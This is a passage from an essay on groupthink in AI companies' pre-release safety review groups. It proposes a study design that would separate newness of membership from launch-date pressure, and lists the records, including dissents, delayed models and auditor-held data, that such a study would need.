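The two explanations make different predictions. If newness keeps reviewers quiet, they should raise fewer objections just after the membership changes, even when the evidence is equally worrying. If commercial commitment keeps them quiet, they should object less often as an announced launch date approaches, however long they have worked together.

To check this, a researcher would need each company to record several things for every model it reviews:

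- who took part, and how many earlier reviews each pair of them had worked on together
- when the company set the launch date, and whether it moved it
- when each important test result reached the group
- what each member recommended in writing before hearing the others
- what the group recommended, and whether the leadership followed it
- what evidence would make the company restrict or withdraw the model

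The records would have to include models that the company delayed or shelved, because a study of releases alone would miss the cases where objections succeeded. Members should write down their views before anyone knows how the release turned out, to avoid the hindsight that affects studies of the Bay of Pigs.

Companies would not need to publish members' names. Reviewers might hide their doubts if they expected them to appear in the news or in court, so an outside auditor could keep the records and publish only the combined results. One company makes too few major releases for a reliable comparison, and even several companies might need years to produce enough cases. In the meantime, a company could at least publish with each release whether the advisory group recommended it, whether the leadership agreed, and how many members dissented.
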